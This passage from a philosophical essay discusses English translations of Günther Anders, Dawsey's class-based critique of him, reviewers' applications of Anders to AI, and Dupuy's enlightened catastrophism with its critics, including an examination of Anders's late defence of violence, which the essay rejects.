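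Müller's translation of the complete first volume, Anders's *The Obsolescence of the Human* (2025), almost certainly came out in December 2025. Most sellers give 23 December, Progressive Geographies' *Günther Anders, The Obsolescence of the Human* (2025) had announced the book for that month, and scholars who cite it give 2025 as the year. Labyrinth Books lists 1 March 2026 and a library supplier in New Zealand 1 April 2026, but these dates probably reflect when copies reached those sellers. The second volume still has no authorised English translation, though an unofficial one circulates online.

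### "Obsolescence" and "gap"

Before Müller's translation, the book had no agreed English title. Writers referred to the obsolescence of man, of human beings or, in e-flux's *Unworldliness* (2024), of mankind. Müller's "the human" keeps the singular of the German *des Menschen*, and so keeps Anders's habit of speaking about everyone at once. Müller discussed this habit in an essay for *Thesis Eleven*, alongside postcolonial criticism of the expression "the human".

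The noun *Antiquiertheit* is harder to translate. Anna Pollmann, writing for the Political Theology Network, notes that "antiquatedness" would be more literal. It sounds odd in English, but the German word is old-fashioned too. She considers "obsolescence" fitting because it connects the book with present fears that machines will make people's skills worthless, but she worries that it draws attention away from time. Unlike "obsolete", which means no longer useful, "antiquated" means belonging to an earlier period, which fits Anders's view that human beings had fallen behind their own products.

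Pollmann connects this with an argument about the past that readers of the bomb essay easily miss. Anders wrote that a nuclear war would kill the dead a second time, because if nobody remained to remember them, he could see no difference between their having lived and their never having lived. One can object that it would still be true that they had lived. But nobody to whom it could matter would be left, and perhaps that is enough for his purpose. The argument gives people a reason to prevent extinction that does not depend on the interests of future generations, which Jonas had difficulty accounting for.

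Another essay in the same Political Theology Network symposium gives a better reason for the word "obsolescence" than its topicality. In early drafts of a novel, Anders invented a creation myth in which the gods finish the world, grow bored and add one more creature, kneaded but not baked. This creature has no purpose, and the world could do without it. Anders spoke at the time of the "unfinishedness" of the human being. If people never had a fixed place in the world, then having no use is the older theme, and lagging behind machines is a later version of it.

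Translators have also disagreed about *Gefälle*, an ordinary German word for a slope or a drop. Müller uses both "gradient" and "gap", Pollmann prefers "discrepancy", and David chose *décalage*, which suggests a lag. "Gap" is the most natural in English but implies two sides with nothing in between. "Gradient" better conveys the descent from making through imagining to feeling. Neither word expresses the lag in time in Anders's definition, which refers, in Müller's translation, to a "growing asynchronicity" between people and their products.

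### Dawsey's objection

The historian Jason Dawsey, who has written on Anders for years, admires Müller's translation. But in *Prometheanism & Human Obsolescence*, an article for the American socialist magazine *Against the Current*, Dawsey (2026) warns that Anders's theory may do more to hinder than to help a struggle for a freer society.

Dawsey objects to the passages in which Anders sets class aside. Anders thought it absurd to distinguish a middle-class problem of the atom bomb from a proletarian one, and wrote that nobody is immune from the Promethean gap, whatever their rank. He called the workplace "the birthplace of the conformist", whereas many Marxists had seen the factory as a school of solidarity. Dawsey points out that Anders turned away from class analysis in the mid-1950s, when capitalist countries were unexpectedly prosperous. Dawsey asks what has become of competition and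 profit in this theory, and who is supposed to resist the rule of machines if the failure lies in the human constitution. He suspects Anders of fetishising technology by attributing to machines a power that comes from social relations.

Anders has a good reply about the bomb. A nuclear war would kill people of every class, and capitalism cannot be the whole cause of the problem, because the Soviet Union built hydrogen bombs without it. Anders insisted that the problem was as pressing in the East as in the West.

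Dawsey's objection is stronger on the question of why the gap grows. The limits of human feeling do not explain who decides to build things or what they gain by it. Competing states and companies have reasons to go on building even if their leaders can imagine the consequences quite well, so a better moral imagination would not be enough to stop them. Anders himself gave grounds for this criticism when he rejected the idea that "we" built the machines. Dawsey doesn't offer an alternative theory, and he says his questions need a longer answer. Still, it seems possible to accept the gap as a description of how people fail to respond to danger while looking elsewhere for the reasons they produce it.

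### What reviewers say about AI

Much of the publicity for the translation concerned artificial intelligence. RealClearBooks' *The Best Books of 2025* (2025) recommends Anders as more penetrating than anything now being written on the subject. Its example is "cozification", Müller's word for how radio and television make distant and alien things seem familiar. The reviewer applies it to chatbots that flatter their users. The comparison is apt, though it leaves open what difference it makes that a chatbot, unlike a television, answers the individual user.

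Elke Schwarz used Anders to discuss AI in the 2019 issue of *Thesis Eleven*, where she argued that people must exercise their moral imagination or their capacity for responsibility will atrophy. In the Political Theology Network's *Technological Totalitarianism* (2026), she focuses on Promethean shame. She argues that people who live among data-processing systems come to judge themselves by speed, precision and capacity for improvement, and feel inadequate. She also quotes a passage in which Anders describes computing machines that take over responsibility while people stand by and wash their hands. This second point is easier to test, because researchers can observe whether officials or soldiers blame a system for their decisions but can't observe shame that people hide.

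Employees of AI companies say that the machines they are building may destroy humanity. Most observers find this absurd, but Bellafiore (2026) writes in *Günther Anders, the Philosopher at the End of the World* that it would not have surprised Anders. The example is less favourable to Anders than Bellafiore suggests. Apocalypse blindness should keep people from taking in the danger, but these employees talk about it constantly. They resemble the nuclear scientists whom Anders had to treat as an exception. They may carry on because they know of the danger without feeling it. But they might also feel it and carry on because they expect a competitor to build the same thing if they stop, a kind of explanation that Dawsey finds lacking in Anders.

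Dries distrusts this way of using Anders. In a 2024 interview he called it a terrible misunderstanding to apply such a philosophy to the present as if its results could simply be transferred. He prefers to adopt the method Anders called "occasional philosophy", which begins with a particular event that puzzles or disturbs the observer, as T.'s hidden hands disturbed Anders in 1942. Bellafiore has found a good occasion by that standard, because people who warn against their own work are puzzling, but explaining their behavior may require studying them and their employers.

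## Dupuy's enlightened catastrophism and its critics, from 2002

Jean-Pierre Dupuy published *Pour un catastrophisme éclairé* ("For an Enlightened Catastrophism") in 2002, the year the first volume of Anders's main work appeared in French. Dupuy taught social and political philosophy at the École Polytechnique in Paris. His book appeared in English about twenty years later as *How to Think About Catastrophe*. He wanted to explain why people who know of a danger carry on as before, and to find a way of announcing a catastrophe that would lead them to change their behaviour.

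### Knowing without believing

Dupuy begins with a remark by the philosopher Henri Bergson about the First World War, as Gillouard (2020) recounts in *L'éthique en temps de catastrophe*. The war had seemed to Bergson both probable and impossible until the day it broke out. Dupuy, writing after the attacks of 11 September 2001, thought this was true of catastrophes in general. People cannot believe in a catastrophe before it happens, whatever they know about it, and afterwards they think it was bound to happen.

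Dupuy rejects the usual reasoning behind the precautionary principle, which is that people fail to act because they are uncertain, so more research is needed. In *Enlightened Doomsaying and the Concern for the Future*, he replies that scientists had been warning of global warming for more than a quarter of a century. Their forecasts of warming by 2100 ranged from two to six degrees, but half of that uncertainty came from not knowing how far people would cut their emissions. He finds it absurd to suppose that people fail to act because they do not know how they will act.

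This shows that uncertainty doesn't fully explain inaction, but disbelief isn't the only other possible explanation. A government may fully believe the forecasts and still do nothing, because cutting emissions costs its voters money now and mostly benefits other people later.

Dupuy's diagnosis resembles Anders's concept of apocalypse blindness, but Anders blamed the limits of imagination and feeling, while Dupuy blames the way people think about the future.

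### What the 2002 book owes to others

Delannoy writes in *Tenir l'impossible pour certain* that Dupuy's first inspiration was Ivan Illich, a critic of industrial society who argued that large institutions end up defeating their own purposes. Childs, in *Making Catastrophe 'Possible'*, a review of the English edition, adds the scientist Heinz von Foerster, who held that the more rigid the relations between individuals are, the more the whole seems to them to have a dynamic of its own that they cannot control.

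Dupuy explicitly acknowledges his debt to Jonas. One chapter sets Jonas against the biblical prophet Jonah, and Dupuy (2010), in *Penser les événements extrêmes*, credits him with the idea of an ethics of the future. But Dupuy thought Jonas's heuristics of fear was "the problem" and not a ready-made solution, because people don't fear a catastrophe they don't believe in. He also says in the 2010 text that he chose the name "enlightened catastrophism" from a taste for provocation.

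Anders seems to have played little or no part in the 2002 book. Childs doesn't mention Anders. Gillouard says that Dupuy takes up Anders's conception of time, but he supports this by citing only Anders's own text, not a passage in which Dupuy refers to it. Dupuy may mention Anders in passing, and some of Anders's thought may have reached him through Jonas. Gillouard considers Anders's influence on Jonas's *The Imperative of Responsibility* decisive, though he notes that Jonas cites Anders there only once.

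### Noah in mourning

Dupuy's first documented use of Anders is in *Petite métaphysique des tsunamis* ("A Short Metaphysics of Tsunamis"), published in 2005. Tonaki notes that the book opens with Anders's version of the story of Noah. In his English text, Dupuy quotes the story from Thierry Simonelli's 2004 book on Anders, which also suggests that Dupuy came to Anders late.

In the parable, Noah is tired of announcing a flood that nobody takes seriously. He puts on sackcloth and ashes, which only someone mourning a child or a wife may wear, and goes into the city. A curious crowd asks who has died. He tells them that many have died, and that they themselves are the dead. When they ask when this happened, he answers, "Tomorrow." The day after tomorrow, the flood will be something that has been, and nobody will be left to remember anyone, so he has come to mourn tomorrow's dead today. Then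 he goes home, washes and enters his workshop. That evening a carpenter knocks and offers to help build an ark, "so that it may become false". Later a roofer joins them, because it is raining over the mountains.

Dupuy reads the Noah story as a picture of time as a loop, in which people look back on the present from a future they treat as settled. Noah does speak of the flood as already past, but the carpenter wants to make the prophecy false, so he must think it can be false. The ark also only allows some people to survive the flood and does not stop it. Noah's mourning dress fits Anders's own theory at least as well as Dupuy's, because it makes his listeners feel a loss they had only heard about, which is what Anders meant by stretching the moral imagination.

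Dupuy also took from the parable the argument that our duty is to ourselves. He thinks basing responsibility on duties to future generations is a dead end, because those generations exist only as a possibility and can give nothing in return. He recalls a joke in which a listener at an astronomy lecture is relieved to hear that the sun will burn up the earth in six billion years, having misheard the figure as six million. Dupuy argues that if human history ends, it also loses its meaning in retrospect, and he quotes Noah's warning that everything that is "will never have existed". This is Anders's idea that the dead would die a second time, and here Dupuy prefers it to Jonas's approach.

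In 2008 Dupuy wrote the preface to *Hiroshima est partout* ("Hiroshima Is Everywhere"), a French collection of Anders's Japanese diary, his letters to Eatherly and a speech on the dead of three world wars. Tonaki values the preface because it sets Anders beside Jonas on responsibility and Arendt on the banality of evil. In *La condition atomique*, a review of the collection, Grandjean regrets that Anders never explains why humanity must continue. Anders thought the question out of place in an emergency, since nobody debates why a drowning man should be saved before jumping in to save him. Grandjean wonders whether that excuse still works sixty-three years after Hiroshima. Dupuy at least tries to answer the question with his argument about the meaning of history.

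### Branching time and projected time

In branching time, the ordinary picture of time, many futures are possible and people's actions decide which one becomes real. A prevented catastrophe is a possible future that did not happen. A warning describes what would happen if nobody acted, so it is not strictly a prediction. Dupuy compares it to radio traffic reports, which announce congestion to keep drivers away from the busiest roads. He objects that people who see many possible futures can always suppose they are heading for a safe one.

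In projected time there is a single, fixed future. Gillouard explains that present actions still cause this future, but that it would have been the same if people had acted differently. A forecaster who thinks this way chooses an image of the future, works out how people will react to it, and keeps the image only if their reaction brings it about. Dupuy's model is French economic planning. The economist Roger Guesnerie said the planners aimed for an image of the future attractive enough for people to want and credible enough to prompt the actions that would make it real.

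Dupuy does not claim that time really works like this. He wants a metaphysics that is consistent and "not true, but useful", as Shores (2022) reports in *Diabolical Diagramming*, and he compares choosing one to choosing a geometry, which the mathematician Henri Poincaré thought a matter of convenience.

### The forecasting paradox

A simple example, which is a reconstruction and not Dupuy's own, shows the difficulty of announcing a catastrophe in projected time. Suppose people believe whatever the forecaster announces. The forecast must then equal the outcome it brings about.

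| Announced future | What people do | Outcome | Does the forecast hold? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prosperity | Invest | Prosperity | Yes |
| Catastrophe | Act to prevent it | Safety | No |
| Safety | Relax | Catastrophe | No |

If R(x) is the outcome that follows when a forecaster announces x, the forecast is correct only if R(x) = x. The economic planner can find such an x, but the prophet of doom cannot, because each of his two possible announcements produces the opposite outcome. In Dupuy's reading, this is why Jonah fled when God sent him to foretell the destruction of Nineveh. He expected the city to repent and God to spare it, which would make him a false prophet. Jonas defends such prophets by arguing that being wrong may be their merit, but this only excuses them and does not make their predictions true.

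Dupuy's solution adapts Guesnerie's formula. The image of the future should be repulsive enough, and credible enough, to set off the actions that would prevent it, "barring an accident" (*à un accident près*). He took this qualification from debates about nuclear deterrence. The strategist Bernard Brodie had argued that deterrence works because nobody can fully rely on it, so leaders who know that an accident could start a war take great care to avoid one. Dupuy likewise wants people to regard the catastrophe as their fate and to keep it improbable by watching it constantly.

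On one reading, the catastrophe is certain but its date is open. This is consistent, because a day without a catastrophe doesn't refute the claim that one will happen some day. It is also close to Anders's view that people might make the "time of the end" endless by continuing to postpone the end. In *Anders et la menace nucléaire*, Dupuy adopts Anders's word for this period of grace, *Frist*, and holds that a nuclear apocalypse will necessarily happen but that we can delay it. Such a belief need not paralyse anyone, since people who know they will die still look before they cross the road. The drawback is that no period of peace, however long, could count as evidence against the forecast.

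On the other reading, the catastrophe keeps a small chance of happening. The example can be extended so that people try harder to prevent the catastrophe the more danger they hear of, and its actual chance is 0.0001 divided by the announced chance. If the forecaster announces certainty, the actual chance falls to 0.01 per cent. If he announces 0.01 per cent, nobody acts and the catastrophe is certain. If he announces 1 per cent, the actual chance is also 1 per cent, so his forecast is correct.

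Forecasting a small chance of catastrophe removes the contradiction only if people work hard to prevent it despite hearing that the chance is small. But Dupuy started from the observation that people don't take mere possibilities seriously. If he is right, they will not act on the consistent forecast. If they would act on it, an ordinary warning would have been enough.

Dupuy would reply that the single fixed future contains both the catastrophe and its absence, superposed, so the accident is not one path among several. Gillouard doubts that this distinction matters in practice, because someone who thinks the catastrophe can be postponed forever is again imagining two futures, one with it and one without. This seems right. Dupuy's solution works logically, but it gives up much of the certainty that was supposed to make the catastrophe credible.

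### Would it move anyone to act?

Shores finds further problems in Dupuy's later versions, where the fixed point is a moment after the catastrophe, by which time it "will have happened". Dupuy moved the fixed point because he thought it inconsistent to fix the catastrophe and then avoid it, and because he feared that people might give up. Shores asks what happens when that moment arrives without a catastrophe. If people then choose a new moment, they accumulate predicted paths that events did not follow, which looks like branching time again. If they leave the date open, simple postponement would achieve the same thing. Shores also asks how the present can cause the future if a different present would not have led to a different future. Dupuy cannot dismiss these questions by saying that his theory only has to be useful, because consistency was one of his own two requirements.

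Shores's main objection is political. The doctrine requires many people, including those who profit from fossil fuels, to adopt the same image of the future, and realising how unlikely this is may discourage people. Shores prefers a view based on Gilles Deleuze's philosophy, in which the future is undecided and people have to fight over it. Cutting emissions achieves little unless the largest emitters take part, which weakens one reply Dupuy could make, that Noah needed only two craftsmen. An ark saves whoever builds it, even if nobody else helps.

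Gillouard adds that the theory suits sudden disasters, such as a nuclear war that begins by mistake, much better than gradual ones. Global warming comes from the everyday working of industrial society, so there is no single accident to postpone. This seriously limits the theory, since Dupuy presents warming as one of his main cases.

Gillouard concludes that the prospect of catastrophe motivates only people who already accept a duty towards those it threatens. He thinks it motivates them more strongly if they regard the catastrophe as under way, with victims they can help now and opponents they can be angry with. He argues that believing a disaster is inevitable need not lead to resignation, citing the philosopher Simone Weil, who predicted in 1934 that industrial society would collapse and worked against oppression until her death. But one life cannot show how most people would respond,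 and Dupuy's view that certainty motivates people also needs evidence about people in general. Gillouard is probably right about distant disasters, but someone who expects to drown tomorrow, like Noah's carpenter, needs no sense of duty to be motivated.

Another objection, from the political scientist Benoît Pelopidas, whom Shores cites, is that people would probably have to have lived through a very severe catastrophe already to be wary enough of a future one, which is just what they want to avoid. This objection applies less to Anders than to Dupuy, because Anders started from Auschwitz and Hiroshima. Thiltges (2023) makes this contrast in *Günther Anders, Dix thèses sur Tchernobyl*, writing that Anders did not need to project himself into a hypothetical future because the catastrophe had already become real. But Anders also had to rely on imagination to get from the destruction of a city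 to the end of humanity.

### Catastrophism as a tool of government

A harsher attack on catastrophism came from the circle around the journal *Encyclopédie des Nuisances*, whose publishing house was one of the two publishers of the 2002 French translation of Anders. Jaime Semprun was a major contributor to the journal. In *Catastrophism, disaster management and sustainable submission*, Riesel and Semprun (2008) argue that governments, international agencies and their experts had adopted the language of catastrophe and were using it to justify more control. When experts urge "humanity" to change its way of life, they are in effect asking governments to make people change it. Riesel and Semprun do not deny the ecological damage. They admit that critics like themselves had expected knowledge of it to cause revolt, and that it had instead helped people adapt and submit. They also complain that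 others had taken over Anders's idea of the whole earth as a laboratory and removed any rebellious intention from it.

They criticise official catastrophism in general, but some of their criticism fits Dupuy. He presented a first version of *Pour un catastrophisme éclairé* in March 2001, at a seminar on risk that the state planning commission had organised with several ministries, according to a note in the 2004 paperback edition. His model was state planning, and in Gillouard's account those who govern announce the future to those they govern. The economist Serge Latouche called the theory a "method of governance".

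None of this shows that Dupuy wanted coercion, and a philosopher who hopes to prevent disasters has good reason to talk to ministries. Riesel and Semprun's argument is also too broad, because a government could misuse any true warning. But the danger is real in a theory that judges an image of the future by its effects rather than its truth, because the people who choose the image then have a reason to hide their doubts. Anders was more careful on this point. Grandjean notes that Anders wanted to limit states' right to do things that harm other states, but rejected a world state because he feared a "planetary dictatorship".

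### Anders's defence of force

The philosopher Renaud Garcia, in À contretemps' *Günther Anders*, complains that Anders has won recognition among "enlightened catastrophists", and that they and the theorists of social collapse have weakened his critique. He points out that Anders wrote about much else, including television, mass sport and slot machines. Garcia makes the charge in passing and doesn't examine Dupuy's texts. His complaint about selective reading is only partly fair. A philosopher may borrow a single idea from another philosopher, and Dupuy's preface introduced a volume in which Anders calls for a strike against the production of nuclear weapons. The charge is more convincing when applied to what Anders wrote after the Chernobyl accident of April 1986.

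Two months after the explosion, Anders addressed ten theses to an international congress of doctors against nuclear war. He called the distinction between military and peaceful uses of nuclear energy a lie, defended those who spread panic, and wanted to "tie the hands" of the powerful. In an interview with the ecological magazine *Natur*, he said that it was necessary to intimidate rulers who threatened millions of people, that violence was justified where it was the only way to achieve non-violence, and that "hope" was only another word for cowardice. He denied that democracy still existed after the victory of the mass media. He later proposed adding to the commandment against killing that people may, and perhaps must, kill those who are prepared to kill humanity.

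Readers protested. One mocked Anders for the verbal radicalism of a frail old man lecturing the young, and another asked whether he wanted to send young people to sacrifice themselves in an imaginary "Green Army Faction". Garcia, who admires Anders, grants that these readers had good reason to react as they did.

Anders's own theory gives further reasons to reject his conclusion. If modern catastrophes come from employees just doing their jobs, as he had argued, killing a few politicians would leave the apparatus running under their successors. He had also insisted that nobody can destroy the knowledge of how to build the bomb. Killing in self-defence makes sense only if it stops the attack, and by his own account these killings would not stop it.

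Dupuy avoids this mistake by relying on a change of belief, but he does not address what to do about people who understand the danger and persist because it benefits them. That question drove Anders to make the mistake. Anders's proposal of a strike answers it better than violence or a new conception of time does. Workers who refuse to build a weapon do not need to convince their employer that the catastrophe is real, though they need enough colleagues to join them.
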